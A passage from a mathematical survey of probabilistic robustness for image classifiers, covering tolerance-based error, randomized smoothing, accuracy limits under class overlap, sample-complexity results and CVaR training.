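and the input meets the tolerance if cap(a/ε) ≤ ρ. Write v_ρ for the smallest distance a that satisfies this. When d is large, the slices follow a bell curve with standard deviation ε/√d, which gives the approximation

v_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires the boundary to be at least 4.2% of ε away, while adversarial robustness requires the full ε.

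| Input | Dimensions d | v_ρ as a share of ε, ρ = 0.01 | v_ρ as a share of ε, ρ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-collision controller | 5 | 79% | 99% |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 8% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4% | 9% |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

In five dimensions, a tolerance of one in a million is nearly as strict as requiring worst-case robustness. On CIFAR-10, making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter only doubles the required distance to the decision boundary. For a flat boundary and an ℓ₂ ball, the tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ that Tit and colleagues used on ImageNet requires a distance of about 2% of ε. The requirement can be even more lenient for an ℓ∞ ball. If the boundary gives every pixel equal weight, ρ = 0.01 requires about 2.4% of the worst-case margin on CIFAR-10.

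The cap formula also gives the tolerance needed to keep the boundary a chosen distance away:

| Required distance, as a share of ε (d = 3,072) | Tolerance ρ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| 90% | about 10⁻¹¹¹⁰ |

The normal approximation is unusable this far from the centre. At a distance of half ε it gives about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which is too large by a factor of 10²⁵, because the bell curve continues forever while the ball ends at ε. The dominant factor is approximately (1 − t²)^(d/2), which shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows for any fixed t.

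### The accuracy cost and the order of the limits

Robey and colleagues use the distance v_ρ to work out how much accuracy a tolerance costs in a simple model. Inputs with label +1 follow a normal distribution around a point μ, inputs with label −1 follow one around −μ, and both have variance 1 in every direction. The radius ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the distance from the origin to either centre. They prove that the best linear classifier under tolerance ρ is the ordinary optimal classifier for a problem in which the centres have moved a distance v_ρ towards each other. The lowest tolerant error then exceeds the lowest clean error by an amount of order

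1/√d for any fixed ρ between 0 and 1/2, and a constant for ρ = 0

They report the same pattern for linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

With equally common labels, ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072, the lowest clean error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The lowest tolerant error is Φ(−2 + v_ρ), which is 2.5% at ρ = 0.01 and 2.8% at ρ = 10⁻⁶. The lowest adversarial error is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. The same classifier achieves all of these errors, because when labels are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between the centres whatever the tolerance.

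Robey and colleagues describe the jump at ρ = 0 as a phase transition, but it exists only when the dimension d goes to infinity first. If ρ stays fixed while d grows, v_ρ and the increase in error both shrink to zero. If d stays fixed while ρ shrinks, v_ρ rises smoothly to ε and the error to 15.9%. The error is 6.7% at the table's tolerance of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. The 1/√d term also omits a factor of Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ), which grows as ρ falls. If ρ falls as fast as 0.75^(d/2), the increase in error does not vanish, however large d is.

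The result is correct, and it matters when the only concern is random noise, because it means that a strict tolerance need not reduce accuracy much. But the reduction is small because in high dimensions the requirement is barely stricter than labelling the clean input correctly. The decision boundary may still be only a few percent of ε from the input, well within an attacker's reach.

### When a small tolerance rules out every failure

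A sufficiently small tolerance does imply adversarial robustness if the network's scores can't change too quickly. Let s be the margin function of Webb and colleagues, but measured against the correct label, so that a positive s means failure. Suppose s has Lipschitz constant L, so moving the input by a distance r changes s by at most Lr. If some perturbation fails with s = m, every point closer to it than m/L also fails.

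If this small ball lies inside the perturbation ball, it makes up a fraction (r/ε)^d of it. If the failing point is at the edge, part of the small ball falls outside, but a cap of it that starts at a distance r²/(2ε) from its centre remains inside. For any r up to ε, therefore,

p(x) ≥ (r/ε)^d · cap(r/(2ε))

A tolerance below the right-hand side rules out every failure with a margin of m or more. Failures with smaller margins could still exist, but the tester can rule them out too by counting a draw as failing whenever s > −m, which requires the correct label to lead by at least m. If any point in the ball had s ≥ 0, all points closer to it than r would have s > −m, and the fraction of failing draws would be at least the right-hand side. A measured fraction below that value therefore proves that no perturbation in the ball fails.

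How small the fraction has to be depends almost entirely on the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image and r = ε/10, the fraction is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰⁷⁵. Even if r equals ε, so that a single failure with margin m would make every input within ε of it fail too, the fraction is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. For a five-dimensional input and r = ε/10, it is 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which about 660,000 failure-free draws would support at 95% confidence.

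The test needs a proven value of L, and the easily computed bounds on L for neural networks are often far too large. Doubling L halves r, which multiplies the number of draws by about 30 in five dimensions and by more than 10⁹²³ in 3,072. For networks with five inputs, branch and bound already gives answers with certainty in seconds. The result is therefore mainly useful for showing that robustness with a tolerance matches adversarial robustness once the tolerance is small enough, though no test could reach such a small tolerance for images.

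### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest failure

Gaussian noise adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to every input value, and so has no fixed radius. For a flat boundary, the failing fraction p under this noise determines the distance to the nearest failure exactly:

distance = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this formula in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples shouldn't be surprising. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest failure is 0.23 away from the original image. Noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

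They tested the formula on neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then used PGD to search for the closest failing point. Some networks were trained ordinarily, others on Gaussian noise and, for CIFAR-10, one on attacks. For most images, the distance to the failing point was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The attack-trained network deviated most, with failures further away than predicted. PGD may miss closer failures, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the true ones.

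The error rate under noise is a fair guide to the typical distance from an input to an error, but it doesn't guarantee that distance for any one input. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. An attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

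By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier fails on a fraction p < 1/2 of noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p) of a failure, whatever the shape of its boundary. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the median noisy copy further from a failure than a flat one does. Ford and colleagues found that their networks were close to this limit. To keep the median noisy copy at least 0.5 from a failure at σ = 0.1, a classifier must fail on fewer than three noisy copies in ten million.

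This gives a firm reason to care about tiny failing fractions, but it applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph. A high error rate proves that failures are close to most noisy copies, but a low one doesn't prove that they are far away, because a thin spike of failures can reach almost to the input and still have very little probability.

With one exception, the training results support the same conclusion. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks and that training on attacks also reduced errors in noise. Several published defences that only made gradients useless to the attacker didn't reduce errors in noise, so a noise test, which needs no gradients, could have exposed them. The exception was a well-known attack-trained MNIST network, which doesn't fit the flat-boundary picture because it resisted small perturbations without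 making fewer errors in noise.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a similar connection on an artificial visual task with nearly unlimited training data. Attacks restricted to realistic images produced 90% fewer errors than unrestricted ones, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect. In both cases the remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary between the classes, where test errors also occur. For natural photographs, training data is limited. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of up to σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, so pushing the failing fraction towards zero on new inputs is itself hard.

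### Randomized smoothing

A low error rate in noise can become a worst-case guarantee if the system changes the classifier it uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a network h with a voted classifier g, which outputs the label that h gives most often on copies of the input with Gaussian noise. They prove a tight guarantee for g. If h fails on at most a fraction p < 1/2 of the noisy copies of x, then g gives the correct label at every point closer to x than

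R = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

At p = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

The proof bounds how quickly the correct label can lose votes as an attacker moves the input. Moving the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. Among all failing regions with a probability of 1%, the region behind a flat boundary again gains probability fastest. The correct label's share of the vote is therefore at least Φ(2.33 − r/σ). With σ = 0.25, this lower bound falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.25 and 63% after 0.5, and it reaches one half at 0.58.

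This is the same formula as for the distance to a flat boundary, but here it gives a guaranteed minimum distance for g, whatever the shape of h's boundary. The guarantee does not apply to h, so a single run of the network may still fail at a distance of 0.02, and it fails on up to 1% of the noisy copies. A supplier who quotes a certified radius of 0.58 must therefore run the vote in the deployed system, which takes many runs of the network for each prediction.

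The radius grows slowly as the failing fraction p falls. At σ = 0.25, a p of one in a million would give a radius of 1.19, but the tester first has to show that p is that small. With 100,000 draws and no failures, the exact binomial bound at 99.9% confidence is p ≤ 0.000069, which gives a radius of 0.95. A million failure-free draws raise it only to 1.09. A larger σ increases the radius, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify.

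Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ₂ perturbations smaller than 0.5. No other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet at the time. The radius is modest, though, since a perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph changes each value by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. On smaller data sets, where other methods could also certify ℓ₂ robustness, smoothing reached higher certified accuracy.

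The same guarantee can also measure failures. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius of the ball around the failing point within which the vote provably keeps the wrong label. Such a ball is direct evidence that the failure is not an isolated point, whereas the Lipschitz argument could only infer this from a bound on L.

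Later research kept the vote but changed the training and the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that add adversarial training or choose the noise level to maximise the certified radius. Symmetric Gaussian noise was still the most common choice. It certifies only round ℓ₂ regions, so other researchers have tried different noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes. Some have also published results on the limits of smoothing.

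### A classifier that fails at the centre

Smoothing corrects errors that h makes on a small share of copies, including an error on the clean input. The tolerant error ignores these errors, but without a vote the user still receives the wrong label when h misclassifies the clean input. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this defect with two data points, one red and one blue. The classifier's red region has a thin spike that reaches the blue point. The blue point gets the wrong label, but nearly all of its perturbations get the right one, so its failing fraction is below ρ and the tolerant error is zero. Under uniform noise the clean input has probability zero, so even ρ = 0 doesn't guarantee that the classifier labels it correctly.

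Their repair counts an input as an error if the classifier mislabels it or if its failing fraction is too high:

repaired error = E[ max{ 1[h(x) ≠ y], 1[p(x) > ρ] } ]

This error equals the clean error plus the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but whose failing fraction exceeds ρ. Only inputs near a decision boundary can contribute to the second term, which Bungert and colleagues call a probabilistic perimeter because they show that it behaves like a measure of the boundary's length. Adversarial error likewise splits into clean error and the share of inputs that are labelled correctly but have a failing point within ε.

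Such inputs occur in real networks, though rarely. Bungert and colleagues drew 100 perturbations around every CIFAR-10 image that a network trained with the method of Robey and colleagues had misclassified. For the vast majority of these images, all 100 perturbations were also misclassified, but for some, most perturbations received the correct label. Training on the repaired objective did not clearly reduce the number of such images. In theory, the best classifier for the repaired objective at ρ = 0 has no such points. Bungert and colleagues attribute the difference in practice to the training algorithm, which estimates the CVaR from a small sample (20 draws per image). The repair is more useful in a specification than in training, because checking the clean label takes only one extra run of the network per input and ensures that no misclassified input counts as robust.

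### What the best classifiers converge to

Another defect of the hard threshold p(x) > ρ is that a sequence of increasingly good classifiers may not converge to a classifier. Bungert and colleagues describe two differently labelled points whose ε-balls overlap, with ρ set to 0.9 times the overlap's share of one ball. Any classifier that gives each label 40% to 60% of the overlap has zero error, however finely the labels alternate. If the labels alternate in equal stripes, then as the stripes become thinner, the classifiers approach a function that equals 0.5 across the overlap and so assigns no label there. Nobody has proved that a best classifier always exists for the hard threshold, with or without the repair.

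Replacing the threshold with the CVaR solves this problem. For the 0-1 loss, the CVaR at one input is

min{ p(x)/ρ, 1 }

so an input with p(x) = 0.005 costs 0.5 at ρ = 0.01 instead of nothing. Bungert and colleagues prove that with this loss a best classifier exists for both the original and the repaired objective, and they study what happens to it as ρ changes.

As ρ falls to zero, the lowest achievable error converges to the lowest achievable adversarial error. This result assumes two labels and allows any classifier, and it covers uniform noise on the ball. It applies only to the lowest achievable error. For a single classifier, the repaired error at ρ = 0 never exceeds the adversarial error but can be far below it.

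The best classifiers need not become adversarially robust as ρ shrinks to zero. An example by Bungert and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows why. Let ε = 1 and place three points on a line at 0, 0.8 and 2.5, with labels 0, 0 and 1 and probabilities 40%, 20% and 40%. The balls around 0.8 and 2.5 overlap, so no classifier can be right everywhere in both. The lowest possible adversarial error is 20%, reached by failing only on the middle point. Consider the classifier that outputs label 1 between 1.5 and 3.5 and at the single point 0.8. Its error at ρ = 0 is also 20%, because the extra point has probability zero under the noise around 0. But an attacker can move the input from 0 to 0.8, so its adversarial error is 60%.

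Changing a classifier on a set of probability zero usually doesn't matter, but here the isolated point is part of the data, so changing its label changes the answer on 20% of inputs. Bungert and colleagues avoid this by having the perturbation distribution Q cover the data too. For example, half of Q's perturbations can come uniformly from the ball and half from the real data inside it. If the best classifiers then converge as ρ falls to zero, their limit is optimal for adversarial error, apart from changes on a set of probability zero. In practice a tester has only a sample of the real data, and most photographs have no other sampled photograph within ε.

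In both objectives, ρ is only a divisor and can exceed 1. As ρ grows without limit, the repaired objective converges to the clean error, while the original converges to zero for every classifier. No value of ρ turns the original into the clean error. Bungert and colleagues conclude that only the repaired version interpolates between adversarial and ordinary training, whereas Robey and colleagues claim that the original does.

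### How strongly a tolerance pushes on the boundary

Bungert and colleagues also let the radius ε shrink while ρ stays fixed. For a smooth boundary and data with a continuous density, the second term of the repaired error, divided by ε, then approaches a constant times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data along it. For adversarial training the constant is 1. With uniform noise and the hard threshold, the constant is 1 at ρ = 0 and zero whenever ρ is at least 1/2, so the limit no longer penalises the boundary's length.

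Between these values the constant equals v_ρ/ε, because a correctly labelled input near a nearly flat boundary has more than a fraction ρ of its nearby inputs misclassified only if it lies closer than v_ρ to the boundary. For 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, the constant is 4.2%. Using the CVaR keeps it above zero but increases it only slightly, to 4.8% at ρ = 0.01 and 1.4% at ρ = 1/2. For small radii, an objective with a 1% tolerance therefore penalises a boundary close to the data about one twentieth as strongly as adversarial training does at the same ε.

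## What a tolerance buys in attainable accuracy and sample size

A 1% tolerance pushes the decision boundary away from the data far less than adversarial training does, so it should be easier to satisfy. How much easier depends on the errors that even the best possible classifier makes where classes overlap, and on whether a learner with limited examples finds that classifier.

### When classes overlap

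Some inputs don't determine their label. The lowest error that any classifier can reach on them is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[ 1 − max_k P(y = k given x) ]

The best classifier picks the most probable label for each input and is wrong whenever a less probable one turns out to be correct. Photographs have this problem because cameras and compression lose information. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, cite a relabelled version of CIFAR-10 in which people gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the images. (A 2025 version of their paper carries the title *Are Probabilistic Robust Accuracy Bounded*.)

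Zhang and Sun ask how much a tolerance adds to this error. Like the repaired error of Bungert and colleagues, their measure requires the correct label on the clean input.

An invented fruit sorter shows the effect in one dimension. It reads the colour of each fruit as a number x between 0 and 1, all readings are equally common, and a fruit with reading x is ripe with probability x. The most accurate rule calls a fruit ripe when x is above 0.5. This rule is almost always right near the ends of the scale, barely better than chance near the middle, and wrong 25% of the time overall.

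Now suppose that uniform noise can shift the reading by up to ε = 0.1. A fruit at distance a from the cutoff has a failing fraction of (0.1 − a)/0.2 if a is below 0.1, and zero otherwise. At ρ = 0.2 it passes only if a is at least 0.06. All fruit with readings between 0.44 and 0.56 therefore count as errors, whichever label the sorter gives them. They make up 12% of the total, and the lowest error rises to 31.4%. If r is the smallest distance that passes, then

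r = ε(1 − 2ρ) and lowest error = 0.25 + r + r²

| Requirement | Smallest distance r that passes | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy only | 0 | 25.0% |
| ρ = 0.4 | 0.02 | 27.0% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.06 | 31.4% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 33.6% |
| ρ = 0.01 | 0.098 | 35.8% |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.1 | 36.0% |

With a single input, a tolerance of 0.01 saves almost nothing compared with adversarial robustness.

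### The bound in many dimensions

Zhang and Sun prove a general version of this relationship for uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball and ρ below 1/2. With d input values, let

r = ε · (1 − (2ρ)^(1/d))

The best accuracy under tolerance ρ at radius ε is then at most the best adversarial accuracy at the smaller radius r. It also lies between the best adversarial accuracy at ε and the best clean accuracy, and it never falls as ρ grows.

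The upper bound has a short proof. Suppose two inputs with different labels both meet the tolerance, and their balls overlap. Any answer the classifier gives at a point in the overlap is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. Each input can have wrong answers on at most a fraction ρ of its ball, so the overlap is at most 2ρ of a ball. Two ℓ∞ balls overlap by more than that if their centres differ by less than 2r in every coordinate. Inputs that meet the tolerance and have different labels are therefore at least 2r apart, so a new classifier that copies the label of the nearest input meeting the tolerance is right everywhere closer than r to each of them.

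The table gives r as a share of ε.

| Input | Values d | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit sorter | 1 | 80% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Aircraft-collision controller | 5 | 28% | 54% | 93% |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.43% |

For a photograph, the bound is hardly stricter than clean accuracy, even at a tolerance of one in a million. The bound is optimistic because it allows classifiers with very irregular boundaries. At ρ = 0.1, a flat boundary that weights every pixel equally must stay about 1.3% of ε away from the input, which is 25 times the figure in the table but still very small.

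### Estimates for real data

Zhang and Sun estimate the limits for two synthetic data sets with two-dimensional inputs (Moons and Chan), FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing), and CIFAR-10. The last column shows the accuracy, under the same tolerance, of networks they trained with the CVaR method of Robey and colleagues.

| Data and radius | Clean limit | Limit at ρ = 0.1 | Adversarial limit | Trained network at ρ = 0.1 |
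|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons, 0.15 | 91.46% | 89.87% | 85.72% | 85.52% |
| Chan, 0.15 | 94.62% | 75.44% | 65.33% | 69.46% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | 96.85% | 91.09% | 75.00% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 94.76% | 90.79% | 67.49% | 90.63% |

On CIFAR-10, the tolerance raises the estimated accuracy limit 23 points above the limit for adversarial robustness. On Chan it recovers only about a third of the loss, which Zhang and Sun suggest may be due to fine detail in how the classes alternate. They also treat the last column as a guide to how much improvement is still possible, which would mean that almost no improvement is possible on CIFAR-10.

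The CIFAR-10 limit can't support that reading. The formula gives r as about a thousandth of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Stored images differ by whole steps, so requiring robustness at this radius adds no error beyond the Bayes error, yet the estimated limit is four points below the clean limit. The most likely cause is the method for estimating class probabilities, which places a smooth bump of density around each example and works poorly with 3,072 input values.

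A measured result also contradicts the estimate. Robey and colleagues report a ProbAcc(0.1) of 91.45% for their network at a radius of 8/255. This is above the supposed limit of 90.79%, even though the radius is four times as large, which makes the requirement stricter. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.3 points. The limits for the two-dimensional data are more believable because densities are much easier to estimate there.

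### Voting over the neighbourhood

Zhang and Sun derive their bound by arguing that the best classifier gives every input the label it gives most often in the surrounding ball. If an input's label isn't the most common one around it, at least half of its perturbations get a different label, so the input already counts as an error at any tolerance below 1/2. Switching it to the most common label can't make its result worse.

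Taking a majority vote over perturbed copies doesn't always improve accuracy under a tolerance, although they conclude that it does. Their argument changes the answer at one input and keeps its neighbours' answers fixed, but the vote applies to every input at once. Suppose that ε = 1, ρ = 0.1 and an input at 0 has the correct label A. The classifier answers A between −1 and 1, except in two gaps at distances 0.05 to 0.15 from the input, and B everywhere else. The input's failing fraction is 0.1, which is within the tolerance. The vote corrects the answers in the gaps, but it also switches all points more than 0.8 from the input to B, because B fills more than half of their neighbourhoods. The failing fraction rises to 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance. The accuracy bound still holds because its proof, which uses overlapping balls, doesn't rely on the vote.

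In their experiments, voting over 100 perturbed copies of each input did raise accuracy at ρ = 0.1 for all twelve combinations of three training methods and four data sets, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10 with ordinary data augmentation, from 76.07% to 81.38%, while the CVaR-trained network gained only 0.14 points. With fewer than 100 copies, voting sometimes lowered accuracy.

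A vote is therefore worth trying on a network not trained for the tolerance, as long as the developer measures the result. With 100 votes per answer and 100 draws per image, this measurement takes 10,000 network runs per image.

### Learning from a limited number of examples

Class overlap can't explain much of the accuracy that image classifiers lose when they must be correct on all but a fraction rho of nearby inputs. The ProbAcc(0.01) of Robey and colleagues' CVaR-trained network is about five percentage points below its clean accuracy, and most of this gap probably comes from training, including the limited number of examples.

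Learning theory describes this limit for a chosen class of classifiers, such as all networks of one design. The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples a learner needs for its error to be within η of the lowest error in the class, with probability at least 1 − α, for any data distribution.

For ordinary classification with two labels, the sample complexity is finite exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. The fruit sorter's cutoff rules have VC dimension 1, because moving the cutoff can give any single reading either label, but no cutoff labels a lower reading ripe and a higher one unripe.

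A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a vote among several members. Training a network is proper learning because the result is always a network of the chosen design. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that some classes with finite VC dimension can't be learned properly under adversarial robustness, however many examples the learner has.

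### What Proposition 4.2 establishes

Robey and colleagues' result on sample complexity, their Proposition 4.2, concerns the 0-1 loss and any perturbation distribution that has a density and covers the whole perturbation set. For any constant ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there exists a class of classifiers whose sample complexity is of the order of

log₂(1/ρ₀) for ρ = 0, and a constant for ρ₀ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − ρ₀

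The constant is also the order of the sample complexity of ordinary learning without perturbations.

The proposition fixes ρ₀ first and then finds a class to suit it, so it implies nothing about a class that a developer has already chosen. The paper's list of contributions states without qualification that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, but the claim in the discussion beside the proposition is only that the two can match. The saving is also modest unless ρ₀ is extremely small, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is about 7 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 20 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶.

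One such class is built from 30 inputs whose perturbation balls are far apart. It has one classifier for each way of choosing 10 of those inputs, about 30 million in total. Each classifier outputs 0 in one pocket of the ball around each of its 10 inputs, and 1 everywhere else. Each pocket fills a billionth of its ball, and no two classifiers share a pocket.

The true label is 1, and the data come from 20 of the 30 inputs, but the learner doesn't know in advance which 20. Under adversarial robustness, a single pocket makes a classifier fail at an input, so each classifier fails at its 10 chosen inputs. One classifier in the class makes no errors on the data, because its 10 chosen inputs are the ones that never occur.

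After 10 examples, the learner has seen at most 10 of the 20 inputs that occur, and it can't tell which of the 20 or more unseen inputs will occur. Whichever classifier it returns fails at 10 inputs, and on average at least 5 of these are among the 20 that occur, so the average error is at least 25%, although zero error was possible. With any tolerance from one in a billion up to just below one, the pockets no longer count and all 30 million classifiers are equally good, so the learner needs no examples.

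### A class that a tolerance does not help

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that a tolerance doesn't always remove this difficulty. For every ρ in [0, 1), they construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at tolerance ρ. The perturbations are ordinary uniform noise in an ℓ_p ball, but the classifiers are unusual.

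The construction adds to each ball a patch of probability exactly ρ on which every classifier in the class answers 0. This shared patch uses up the whole tolerance. At a given input, a classifier without a pocket has a failing fraction of exactly ρ and passes, while a pocket raises the fraction slightly above ρ and makes the classifier fail. The learner therefore has the same problem as under adversarial robustness.

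The VC dimension is at most 1. To label two inputs in every combination, the class would need two different classifiers that answer 0 at the first input and disagree about the second. But only one classifier answers 0 in any given pocket, and all classifiers agree on every point outside the pockets.

Raman and colleagues prove that for any number m of examples there is such a class on which every proper learner has error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for some data distribution, even though one member of the class has a tolerant error of zero. These numbers come from the same counting as above, since an error that averages 1/4 and can't exceed 1 must be above 1/8 at least one time in seven. From these classes they build a single class on which proper learners fail for every m. An improper learner could answer 1 everywhere, which would be perfect on these data, but a proper learner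 can't because that function isn't in the class.

Robey and colleagues show that a tolerance reduces the number of examples needed to learn some class, and Raman and colleagues show that for another class it doesn't help proper learners at all, so the two results are compatible. The two examples here differ in the patch, and its effect depends on the exact tolerance. Every classifier passes at the chosen inputs if the tolerance rises above ρ by more than the size of a pocket, and every classifier fails there if it falls below ρ.

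Neither result shows whether image networks need fewer examples under a tolerance, because both rely on classifiers that nobody would train in practice. Raman and colleagues do show that finite VC dimension does not, in general, guarantee that ordinary training can learn a classifier that is robust within a tolerance.

### Losses without a sharp threshold

The difficulty comes from the jump in the loss at p(x) = ρ, where a pocket of any size can turn a pass into a failure. Raman and colleagues prove that it disappears if the loss is a Lipschitz function of the margin 1 − 2p(x), meaning that a small change in the failing fraction changes the loss only a little. Any class with finite VC dimension V is then properly learnable, and the learner only has to pick the classifier with the lowest loss on the training examples. The number of examples needed is at most of the order of

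( V·L²·ln(L/η) + ln(1/α) ) / η²

where L is the Lipschitz constant. For one fixed perturbation, the shifted inputs are simply another data set, on which the class is no more complex than before. Averaging over perturbations adds no complexity, and the Lipschitz function multiplies it by at most L.

The average-case error is one such loss, with Lipschitz constant L = 1/2. Another is the CVaR of the 0-1 loss, min{p(x)/ρ, 1}, with L = 1/(2ρ). Lowering ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the upper bound on the number of examples by more than 100, though the true number may be much smaller.

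Raman and colleagues prove that some classes with infinite VC dimension, which are not learnable in the ordinary sense, are properly learnable under these losses. One example is the class of all classifiers that answer 1 except at finitely many points. These classifiers can label any finite set of inputs in every combination, but uniform noise hits the exceptional points with probability zero, so the loss is the same for all of them.

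### Comparing with a stricter requirement

A developer who needs the hard threshold can still get a guarantee by training for a stricter tolerance than the one claimed. Let ρ* be smaller than ρ, and let the learner choose the classifier with the lowest tolerant error at ρ* on the training examples. Raman and colleagues prove that, with enough examples,

tolerant error at ρ ≤ lowest tolerant error in the class at ρ* + η

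The proof uses a ramp loss that is 0 when the fraction of nearby inputs classified incorrectly is at most ρ*, then rises linearly to 1 at ρ. This loss is Lipschitz, so its average on the training examples is close to its true average. It is never greater than the loss at tolerance ρ* or less than the loss at tolerance ρ. The number of examples grows with 1/(ρ − ρ*)². For a claim at ρ = 0.01, this factor is 40,000 after training at ρ* = 0.005 and a million after training at ρ* = 0.009.

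The guarantee is useful only if some classifier in the class has low error at the stricter tolerance ρ*. In the class with the shared patches, every classifier fails any stricter tolerance at the chosen inputs, so the lowest error at ρ* is 100% and the guarantee gives no useful bound. For images, the stricter tolerance should be only slightly harder to meet. With a flat boundary and noise in an ℓ₂ ball, moving from 0.01 to 0.005 increases the required distance to the boundary by about 11%, from 4.2% to 4.6% of ε on CIFAR-10.

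The strictest comparison is with adversarial robustness, where ρ* = 0. Raman and colleagues show that the classifier with the lowest adversarial error on the training examples has a tolerant error at ρ at most η above the lowest adversarial error in the class. The number of examples required grows with 1/ρ². The guarantee holds for every perturbation distribution on the set, and the learner doesn't need to know which one applies. This helps a developer who can't say what noise to expect. But the lowest adversarial error in the class may be high. The theorem also assumes that the learner minimises adversarial error exactly, whereas adversarial training relies on attacks that can miss failing points.

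## Training a classifier to meet the tolerance

The learning guarantees assume that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest error on its training examples. For a neural network, the search for that classifier uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change to the weights almost never moves a failing fraction across ρ, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize the tolerant error directly.

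### From the quantile to the CVaR

If we score each prediction by its cross-entropy loss instead of as right or wrong, the requirement becomes a quantile of the loss, the ρ-essential supremum. Suppose ten perturbations of one image give losses of 0.1 (seven times), 0.5, 2.0 and 4.0. With ρ = 0.2, the quantile excludes the two largest losses and equals 0.5.

| Measure of the ten losses | Value | Draws that the gradient comes from |
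|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | all ten, with equal weight |
| Quantile at ρ = 0.2 | 0.5 | only the draw with loss 0.5 |
| CVaR at ρ = 0.2 | 3.0 | the draws with losses 2.0 and 4.0, half each |
| Maximum | 4.0 | only the draw with loss 4.0 |

A gradient step on the quantile would target the draw with loss 0.5, which already has a probability of 61% on the correct label, and not the two bad draws. The quantile also isn't smooth, because its gradient jumps from one draw to another when two losses swap ranks.

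The quantile is also not convex. Halfway between any two points, a convex function is no higher than the average of its values at those points, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. Suppose that draws 1 and 2 have a loss of 4 and the other eight have none. At ρ = 0.2 the quantile is 0, and it is also 0 if draws 3 and 4 have the loss of 4 instead. Halfway between these two cases, four draws have a loss of 2 and the quantile is 2, which is above the average of 0.

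CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, avoids these problems. It can't be lower than the smallest loss in that worst fraction, which is at least the quantile, so

ρ-ess sup ℓ ≤ CVaR at ρ

Robey and colleagues cite a 2007 result that no convex upper bound on the quantile is tighter than the CVaR. They add that the two are equal at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. By their definition, however, the ρ-essential supremum at ρ = 1 is the smallest loss, which is 0.1 in the example, while the CVaR is the mean loss, which is 0.72.

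An image meets the tolerance if its CVaR is below ln 2, or about 0.693. When the network gives a wrong label, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2. An image with a failing fraction above ρ therefore has a CVaR of at least ln 2. An image with a higher CVaR can also meet the tolerance. At most two of the ten draws above can be failures, so that sample meets a tolerance of 0.2 although its CVaR is 3.0. Training on the CVaR thus continues to reduce the loss on images that already pass.

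The CVaR is practical to train on because it has a second form:

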